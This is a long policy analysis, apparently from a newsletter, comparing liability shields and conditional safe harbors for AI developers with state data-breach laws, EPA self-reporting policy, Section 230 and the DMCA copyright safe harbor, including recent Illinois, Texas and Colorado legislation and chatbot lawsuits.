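
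SB 3444 would leave developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct, so Anthropic overstated its reach when it told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". But the harms the bill does cover are among those that developers worry about most. At an Illinois hearing in April 2026, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). A developer that finds such a danger in its own tests and releases the model without good safeguards looks more reckless than one that never ran the tests. SB 3444 would therefore give developers some reason to test less thoroughly, much as California's Judiciary Committee feared that SB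 813 would discourage companies from looking for dangers.

Neither bill creates a fund to pay people who lose their right to sue, although Congress created a compensation fund for oil spills. Victims, their insurers and public services would bear the cost of an accident.

### OpenAI's reversal and the passage of SB 315

Cunningham described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative, and the company testified in favor of it. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

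Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April and backed SB 3261, a bill from State Senator Mary Edly-Allen. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary in *SB3261* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. It would also provide for outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties.

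In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony obtained by Transformer that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to the testimony, OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had said nothing about the shield, and some people took its silence for approval.

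This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. Developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield, so a developer that published nothing would have broken no rule. The bill's only free-standing duty was not to mislead the Attorney General when certifying an agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI's change of position was still substantive. Along with Anthropic, it endorsed SB 315, which succeeds SB 3261 and requires outside audits. This was apparently the first time OpenAI had backed such a requirement in a state bill, according to Transformer. New York had earlier removed a similar requirement from its RAISE Act because of industry opposition. However, the idea of a shield still has an advocate at OpenAI in Ball, whom the company hired in June as its head of strategic futures.

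SB 3444 never left committee. On May 22, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 315 passed the same month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but have been unwilling to (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

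The RISE Act has attracted less attention. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

The law Illinois passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to publish safety documents and offers no liability shield in return. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue over a violation of the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

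The developer in the example would probably owe no penalty under SB 315, because it did what it promised in its weak framework. The annual audit might also have missed the problem, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and reviews its internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The bereaved families and the injured patients could still sue for negligence, and the framework might help them, because it would show that the developer never planned to test long conversations. Under SB 3444, the same document would have helped defeat the families' claims.

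### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, Edly-Allen introduced a bill that took the opposite approach to developer liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) sets out product liability claims against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create similar claims under federal law. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care over design or warnings. They would also be strictly liable if a defect made a product unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

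In the nerve agent case, the families would have a good negligence claim. The bill counts testing as part of a product's design, so they could argue that the developer should have tested long conversations. They would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but a filter that works in long conversations seems to qualify. For the strict liability claim, they would still have to persuade the court that the product was defective and that the attacker's misuse was foreseeable.

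Unlike a safe harbor, the AI LEAD Act lets a court find a product defective even if it complies with the applicable safety statutes and regulations, though the court may consider compliance in the developer's favor. If the product violates one of those rules, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. The Act therefore gives developers a strong reason to meet the official standard and a reason to go further when they know the standard is inadequate, whereas SB 3444 gives them only the first reason.

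The AI LEAD Act also reverses the RISE Act's treatment of professionals. A doctor who only used the system as intended could be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer was also being sued and could pay. Lummis wants professionals to be ultimately responsible for the advice they give, whereas Durbin and Hawley would make the developer pay for defects in its product. The developer is usually better placed to fix a fault that affects thousands of users, but a doctor may be better placed to notice that a dose is wrong for a particular patient. This is an argument for letting patients sue both when both were careless.

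Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, from October 2026, has the same general aim. The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further for the worst cases, because it would impose strict liability at almost the same thresholds where SB 3444 would have removed liability. Under the model bill, the families of the 150 people who died in the attack could recover damages without showing that the developer did anything wrong.

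Industry groups have both practical and constitutional objections to treating AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the April hearing in Illinois that product rules fit AI badly because it changes constantly and responds to what users type. Abbate also argued that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment by restricting the public's access to information. The constitutional argument is most plausible when somebody sues over an opinion or general information, and much weaker when the claim is that a developer failed to test a filter.

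### Whether federal preemption depends on compliance

Federal law can also shield developers through preemption, by overriding state laws that give people the right to sue. The RISE Act would block a state-law claim only if the developer being sued had met the conditions for immunity, so a developer that published nothing could still face lawsuits in every state.

The preemption deal under discussion in 2026 had a different structure. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would trade child safety and deepfake protections for some preemption of state AI laws. Such preemption normally covers every company in an industry, including those that break the new federal rules. A developer that ignored the child safety provisions might face a federal penalty, but it would still be exempt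 from the preempted state laws.

The draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which Transformer covers in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would make audits compulsory. This is also different from relieving a developer of state obligations in return for accepting an audit.

SB 3444 would have stopped applying if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements. Developers would then have lost their Illinois shield even if Congress had not replaced it.

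SB 315 contains a more careful version of conditional relief. The state's emergency management agency can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as Illinois's and come with equivalent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and Illinois will treat it as complying with SB 315 to the extent that it follows them. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 315. The relief covers only the duties in SB 315, so the developer's victims can still sue it for negligence.

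## Data-security and AI laws that already reward compliance in court

SB 3444 and the RISE Act never became law, but Ohio has offered companies a similar bargain for data breaches since 2018. If hackers steal personal data from a company and the victims sue, the company can defeat their claims by proving that its security program followed a recognized standard. Several states have since passed similar laws, and Texas and Colorado have applied the idea to AI. The AI versions protect companies much less because they apply only to claims brought by the state attorney general, not those brought by injured people.

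### What an Ohio company must prove

Ohio's Data Protection Act gives companies an affirmative defense. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written security program. The program must protect against anticipated threats and against intrusions likely to lead to identity theft or fraud. How extensive it must be depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

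The program must also "reasonably conform" to a framework on the statute's list. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards. Hospitals, banks and other companies subject to certain federal security rules can qualify by conforming to those rules instead. These companies must follow the rules anyway, so the defense adds no new requirements and only makes a violation more expensive. The law can have more effect in unregulated industries. The law firm Wilson Elser says such laws aim to encourage good practice even in sectors with no specific security requirements.

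Businesses have long struggled to know what counts as "reasonable" security (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis 2023). Ohio's list gives them a more definite target, but the phrase "reasonably conform" leaves some uncertainty. NIST's standards have no standard certification process, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a company cannot just show the court a certificate. It will probably need records and expert witnesses, and the victims can hire their own experts.

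The defense covers tort claims that poor security led to a breach, if the victims sue under Ohio law or in an Ohio court. It does not cover claims that the company broke a contract or violated a consumer protection statute. Customers in other states may also be able to sue at home under their own state's law. A national company therefore can't rely on Ohio's defense for most of its exposure.

Among the claims it covers, the defense matters most when a company follows the framework but is careless in some way the framework doesn't address. A company that took every sensible precaution would probably have won without it. Suppose a company skips a $20,000 precaution that would have prevented $1 million in expected losses. The company is negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but it can still defeat the claim if its program as a whole conforms to the framework.

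Ohio's law also gives companies a year to conform to a revised framework after the final revision is published. The legislature therefore doesn't have to amend the law each time a framework changes, but it lets NIST and the other bodies on the list control the future standard. A year's delay would be harder to defend for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

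### Weaker copies in other states

Utah and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2021. Utah's largely follows Ohio's, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks its differences could on balance protect companies slightly more. But one difference favors victims, because a Utah company loses the defense if it knew about a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, and that threat caused the breach.

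Connecticut offers much less. A company with a qualifying program avoids only punitive damages, the extra sum a court can add to punish a defendant (Gavejian and Lazzarotti, 2021). It must still compensate victims for their losses. The reward is probably small, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and a company that has kept up a serious security program is unlikely to have behaved that way.

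Texas made the same choice in 2025, in a law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password policies and staff training, but one with 100 or more must follow a recognized framework. Scaling the requirements to size addresses a problem with Ohio's approach, under which a full NIST program may cost a very small business more than the protection is worth.

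In October 2025, RIMS, a professional society for risk managers, counted six states with such laws: Connecticut, Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) describes all six states' laws as protection from punitive damages, which understates the protection Ohio's law gives.

### Have the data-breach laws improved security?

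There appears to be no published study of whether these laws led companies to adopt better security or suffer fewer breaches, and no public survey or insurance data that would settle the question. Insurers would be a good source of data, because they ask applicants about their security and could charge less in Ohio if the defense reduced claims. Even a rise in the use of NIST's framework would be hard to interpret, since a company may adopt it to satisfy a customer or an insurer rather than to qualify for the defense.

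Ohio's legislative staff predicted in 2018 that the law would discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others faster. There is little case law so far. The legal database Counsel Stack, in its entry on the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, lists two 2025 decisions as related to the defense. In one, a federal court let a negligence claim against the benefits company CBIZ proceed but dismissed several other claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). In the other, *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), the Ohio Court of Claims dismissed a proposed class action over a breach at the state lottery. Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, which test the complaint before either side has to prove anything, so they are poor evidence of how well the defense works.

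The nearest research concerns laws that make companies notify people whose data has been stolen. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no effect on breaches, even though having to announce them should give companies more reason to prevent them. The estimates were precise enough to make a large undetected benefit unlikely, and the result held across different kinds of firms, breaches and laws. Ohio's approach might still work better, since it relies on liability rather than publicity, but the study is a good reason not to assume that it does.

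Supporters argue mainly from incentives. In *Carrot Beats Stick*, Curtiss (2026) argues for reforming cybersecurity through safe harbors, with healthcare as the main example. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told Government Technology that Ohio's law was "a promising model". The Center wrote one of the frameworks on Ohio's list, so it benefits when states reward companies for using that framework.

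### The AI defenses in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly prohibits building or deploying AI with certain bad intentions, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. The act is known for rewarding companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, companies must do more than follow the framework to earn that reward, though they can sometimes earn it without following the framework at all.

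The defense protects a company that discovers its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or state agency guidelines, whether or not it follows NIST's guidance. A company that discovers its violation through an internal review is protected only if it also substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework.

This defense fits the rest of the act badly, because the prohibitions depend on intent and a company rarely needs testing to find out what it intended. The management of a large company might, however, learn from testing what one of its teams intended. The text also doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, though a court might be reluctant to excuse a company that found a violation and carried on. The act adds a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but this probably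 helps companies little, because carelessness alone doesn't violate the prohibitions.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a more coherent version. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and it presumed that a company had done so if it met the act's detailed requirements. As enacted (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), it also gave a defense to a company that could prove it had discovered and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with both NIST's AI framework and the international standard ISO 42001, or with an approved equivalent.

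The Colorado defense was never really tested. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Attorney General Phillip Weiser later confirmed that he would not enforce the original act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

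The replacement has neither the presumption nor the defense. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to give people notices, explanations and a chance of human review when automated systems influence important decisions about them. Complying with it is no defense to a claim under any other law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* plays down the loss of the defenses. That seems right, since the legislature also removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to run a risk-management program.

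Colorado's replacement law still contains one small conditional privilege. The law voids contracts in which a developer or its customer agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination, but a developer that gave its customers the required documentation can still enforce such a contract when a customer uses the system in a way the developer never intended.

| Law | What the company must do | What it gains | Status in December 2026 |
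|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, data breaches (2018) | Follow a listed security framework | Defeats victims' tort claims | In force |
| Connecticut, data breaches (2021) | Run a qualifying security program | Avoids punitive damages | In force |
| Texas, data breaches (2025) | Run a program suited to its size | Avoids punitive damages | In force |
| Texas, AI (2025) | Discover its own violation by a listed method | Defeats a state enforcement action | In force |
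| Colorado, AI (2024) | Discover and cure its own violation while following listed frameworks | Defeats a state enforcement action | Unenforced, with a replacement due in January 2027 |

### Why a defense against the state is worth less

Only each state's attorney general can enforce the Texas and Colorado AI laws, and the defenses apply only to those enforcement actions. Someone harmed by an AI system can't sue under either law, but the defenses don't block a suit under ordinary tort or discrimination law.

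These defenses can differ greatly in value. If a breach exposes the data of 500,000 people and each could recover $200, a successful defense in Ohio saves the company $100 million. In Texas, the maximum penalty for an AI violation is $200,000 if the company cannot cure it and $12,000 if it can, plus up to $40,000 for each day the violation continues. A company with many violations could owe far more, but the attorney general would have to find and pursue those violations. Colorado's replacement law gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first year, on the assumption that enforcement and rulemaking will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

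Companies can also avoid penalties more easily, by curing a violation after they are notified of it. The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if it cures the violation and documents the cure within that time. If the violation is curable, a company that did nothing to prepare can therefore end up as safe as one that spent heavily on NIST compliance. Colorado's replacement law has a similar 60-day period until 2030, but waiting for a notice is riskier there because the attorney general can skip the period for knowing or repeated violations.

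Enforcement may be lenient in other ways too. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind future decisions, and asks for a formal grace period. In a signing statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor tells agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law ends up prohibiting states from enforcing AI rules.

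### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

The Texas and Colorado defenses reward companies for finding their own violations, but neither requires them to tell the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires disclosure under its audit policy, in its current form since 2000. A company must generally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and fix it within 60 days. It must also report the violation before the government or a private plaintiff would have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

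An EPA penalty usually has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The EPA waives the first part for a company that meets all the conditions, and reduces it by 75% if the only unmet condition is finding the violation through systematic auditing. It can still collect the second part, because otherwise a company could break the rule for years, then confess and keep the savings.

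This makes confession unattractive when the violation was profitable. Suppose a company saved $3 million by not installing required equipment and would face a further $2 million penalty for the seriousness of the violation if caught. Confessing would cost $3 million and being caught would cost $5 million, so on money alone the company should stay silent unless it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of being caught. If it had instead saved only $50,000 by not filing a report, with the same $2 million at stake, confessing would be cheaper if the chance of being caught were above about 2.4%. Leniency should therefore work best for paperwork violations. A developer that skipped months of safety testing to release a model before its rivals would be closer to the first case, and the government would need inspections or whistleblowers to catch it.

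Proposals for frontier AI auditing have so far focused on protecting people other than developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for auditors and good-faith safety researchers, provided the auditors follow established best practices. Such protection could matter to researchers who have to attack a model to test it. Brundage and colleagues explicitly aim to avoid a "liability gap" and rely on other incentives for developers, such as government contracts that require audits. Ball, who favors a liability shield for developers, and Weil, who favors more liability, are among the paper's many contributors, who did not have to endorse everything in it.

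The White House's November 2026 advice on incident reports is closer to the EPA's policy because it offers leniency to the developers themselves. But neither the advice nor the policy stops private lawsuits. A developer that reports a dangerous failure may avoid a regulator's penalty but give victims evidence to use against it in court, so leniency from regulators is least likely to encourage reporting when people have already been hurt.

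## Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor for online services

Unlike the EPA's audit policy, Section 230 blocks many private lawsuits, and since 1996 it has required almost nothing from online services in return. In 1998 Congress gave the same services a safe harbor from copyright claims, but only if they met several conditions. Because the two statutes cover many of the same companies, they allow a comparison between a nearly unconditional shield and a conditional one.

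### Why Section 230 has almost no conditions

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards, and a New York court held that this made it a publisher, responsible for a defamatory post it had left up. CompuServe, a rival that did not review posts, had won a similar case in 1991. Services therefore had a legal reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by protecting services whether or not they moderate.

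A condition on Section 230's protection could have brought some of the problem back. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had put Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for offensive T-shirts posted on AOL. Zeran complained to AOL, and sued when more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after the complaints. If a complaint could end the protection, services would usually find it easier to delete a post than to investigate it.

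Section 230's exceptions, which include federal criminal law and intellectual property, depend on the type of claim and not on how the service behaves. A service that ignores every complaint therefore has the same protection as one that employs thousands of moderators.

The main limit on Section 230 is that it covers only information that somebody else provided. A service loses its protection for any content it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to Roommates.com, which made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and the kind of housemate they wanted. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles by requiring these answers, but was not responsible for what users wrote in an open comment box.

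### Rulings on chatbots and image generators

Section 230 does not seem to cover a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot composes them itself. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, Reason reports. A developer could reply that the user supplied the prompt and other people wrote the training data. That argument is plausible when a chatbot repeats what a user typed, but much less so when it makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person.

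The most direct recent ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where victims of a stock fraud alleged that Meta's AI tools had written text and made images for the scammers' ads. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds. The same day, the judge accepted Meta's Section 230 defense in *Suddeth v. Meta* because the plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 does not cover new material from a generative model.

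The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but they lost because the judge held in June that federal securities law bars state-law claims of that kind.

Developers of chatbots have mostly defended themselves in other ways:

| Ruling | What the AI produced | Role of Section 230 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025 | Conversations with a boy who died by suicide | Not raised | Most claims went ahead |
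| *Walters v. OpenAI*, May 2025 | A false accusation of embezzlement | None in the ruling | OpenAI won |
| *Bouck v. Meta*, March 2026 | Text and images for scam ads | Raised without success | Dismissed in June on other grounds |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, July 2026 | False accusations of sexual assault and other crimes | Not among Google's arguments for dismissal | Case went ahead |

A researcher who worked on the *Garcia* case told Fortune (2025) that by staying silent about Section 230, Character.AI in a way recognized that the defense probably does not work for chatbots. In the Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) writes that Google sought dismissal on three grounds: that Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or knowing or reckless falsehood. Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI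 output can be defamatory.

Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to a commentary from AEI, a think tank. The commentary argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output and that this would defeat most tort claims. If courts agreed, developers would have a stronger shield than Section 230, and Congress could not simply attach safety conditions to it.

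OpenAI has been more willing to use Section 230. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that Section 230 bars their claims, according to an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The argument could matter in many other cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

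For image generators, the main cases concern Grok, xAI's chatbot. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. The case could test the limits of the statute, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (2026). Other Grok cases have stalled over where they should be heard, which does not settle whether Section 230 applies. xAI wants to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, and a New York judge refused in July to pause the transfer of another case there (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

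xAI has also sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, and The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes its complaint as saying that Harwood used "misleading prompts" to get around the safeguards. This may help xAI to shift the blame, but it would not be enough to win under Section 230. Even if a user is mainly responsible for an image, xAI loses the protection if it is responsible in part.

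### Proposals to change Section 230

The best-known proposal to make Section 230 immunity conditional comes from law professor Danielle Citron and legal commentator Benjamin Wittes. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), they suggested limiting the immunity to services that take "reasonable steps" to prevent or address unlawful uses. A court would consider the service's general practice, not only the disputed post. A social network with a working complaints system would keep its immunity even if it missed one threat, but a site that encouraged users to post intimate photos of former partners would lose it. The victim would still have to prove that the site had broken some other law.

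The weakness of this test is that courts need evidence to apply it. A judge can often tell from the complaint alone that a user wrote a post, but may need internal documents and expert witnesses to decide whether a service's moderation was reasonable. By the time the judge has these, the service has paid for much of the lawsuit it wanted to avoid.

The EARN IT Act, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2020, tried to define more clearly what an online service must do to keep its Section 230 immunity from claims about child sexual abuse material. A 19-member commission would write best practices for fighting such material. A service could keep its immunity by certifying that it followed them or by adopting reasonable measures of its own. Critics feared that the commission would discourage end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading its users' messages.

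In July 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee amended the EARN IT Act to make the best practices voluntary and remove the immunity for these claims altogether. A service that followed every recommendation would have been as open to lawsuits as one that followed none, although its efforts might have helped it in court. California's legislature made a similar change to SB 813, keeping the audits but removing the legal reward. The EARN IT Act's sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023, but it never became law.

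Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once, in a 2018 law known as FOSTA. The law lets victims of sex trafficking sue websites that knowingly took part in the trafficking, and lets states prosecute those websites. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. FOSTA is an exception for one subject, not a conditional privilege, because a website cannot regain immunity by screening its advertisements well.

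Some services responded by leaving the market. Within days of the vote in Congress, Craigslist closed its personals section, including the parts that had nothing to do with prostitution. There is less evidence of benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had brought charges under the new criminal provision only once in about three years, and that no victim had won damages under the accompanying civil provision. The office also found that the online commercial sex market had spread across more sites, some of which had moved abroad, making it harder for the police to gather evidence.

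FOSTA was only one cause of this. The federal government seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, under older statutes a few days before the president signed FOSTA. In *Erased* (2020), a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, most of the roughly 100 online respondents reported less financial stability after FOSTA, but they had lost Backpage at almost the same time, and the sample was small and self-selected. Craigslist's exit is better evidence about incentives, because the company said it was reacting to the law. It would have had an alternative to leaving if good screening had been enough to keep its immunity.

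Other bills would remove the immunity without offering a way to earn it. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have excluded claims about generative AI from the immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would also make AI developers liable for negligence and, in some cases, strictly liable for harm.

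Repealing Section 230 would hurt social networks far more than chatbot developers, whom it may not protect anyway. Repeal could also conflict with the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, which requires a similar protection for platforms. For chatbots, the new grounds for liability in Blackburn's draft probably matter more than the repeal.

### The conditions of the copyright safe harbor

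Section 230 does not cover copyright, so online services in the 1990s risked having to pay for their users' infringements. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a service that meets certain conditions does not have to pay damages when its users infringe copyright through activities such as transmitting data or posting files.

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the conditions of the copyright safe harbor depend on the type of service. A site that hosts users' files must remove infringing material quickly when a copyright owner notifies it, and must also act if it learns of specific infringements another way. An internet access provider has no such duty because it has nothing to take down. But every service must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

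The DMCA does not require services to monitor their users. A service that fails to meet the conditions loses the safe harbor, but the copyright owner must still prove that the service broke the law.

### How Cox lost the safe harbor and still won

In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox Communications, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and was supposed to end with termination. Over the two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

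In a 2018 case brought by the music company BMG, a federal appeals court ruled that Cox had not reasonably implemented a termination policy and could not use the safe harbor. Sony and other record companies then sued over more than 10,000 songs and recordings. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. The law allowed up to $150,000 per work because the jury found the infringement willful.

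In 2024 the appeals court found that Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, so it rejected one of the two grounds for liability and threw out the award. It upheld the other ground, that Cox had kept serving people it knew would infringe, and ordered a new trial on damages.

That trial never took place, because the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox on March 25, 2026. Seven justices held that a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the service encouraged infringement or was tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringers was not enough to make it liable. Sony objected that the DMCA's safe harbor would then be pointless for access providers, but the majority replied that the DMCA only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable.

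Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She thought access providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). By contrast, law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) call the decision a "welcome corrective" in *Getting Online Copyright Right*.

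Other services may still want the safe harbor. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most will keep following the DMCA's rules for extra protection. That prediction is more convincing for a video site than for an access provider, because the video site stores the files itself and may profit directly from infringement. The Supreme Court did not decide when such profits make a service liable.

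### A shield is worth only the liability it removes

The Cox litigation shows that a court can destroy the value of a conditional shield without changing either the shield or its conditions. Let C be the yearly cost of meeting the conditions, P the yearly chance that an unprotected company would have to pay damages, L the amount of those damages, and D the yearly legal costs that the shield saves. If the shield is complete, and leaving reputation aside, a company gains by complying when:

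C < P × L + D

Suppose meeting the copyright safe harbor's conditions would cost an access provider $10 million a year, for investigating complaints and replacing the subscribers it cuts off. If the provider otherwise faces a 5% chance each year of a $1 billion judgment, the safe harbor saves it $50 million a year in expected damages, so it should comply. If a Supreme Court ruling reduces that chance to 0.1%, the safe harbor saves only $1 million a year in damages. Even if it also saves $2 million a year in legal costs, the provider is better off ignoring the conditions.

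A large potential judgment does not guarantee compliance. Cox kept its weak policy despite the risk of enormous damages, and the appeals court found evidence that it had kept known infringers connected because it wanted their fees. Cox may have misjudged the risk, or it may have cared more about a certain, immediate loss of revenue than about a judgment that might come years later.

Much of Section 230's value lies in D. Plaintiffs who get around the statute often lose for another reason, as in *Bouck*, so the main benefit to a service may be a quick and cheap dismissal. The Ninth Circuit reduced that benefit in August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of making its social networks addictive to young people, and the trial judge had allowed many of the claims to continue. Meta tried to appeal immediately, but the court held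 that Section 230 is only a defense to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid the lawsuit. A service that fails to get a case dismissed will therefore usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal.

After the Ninth Circuit's decision, trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start, but a mistake by the trial judge has become more expensive for the service. Techdirt's title, *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), therefore goes too far. Section 230 also covers fewer claims than it once seemed to. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that it does not bar claims about Instagram's allegedly addictive design, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). As Section 230 becomes less valuable, Congress can demand less from companies that want to keep it.

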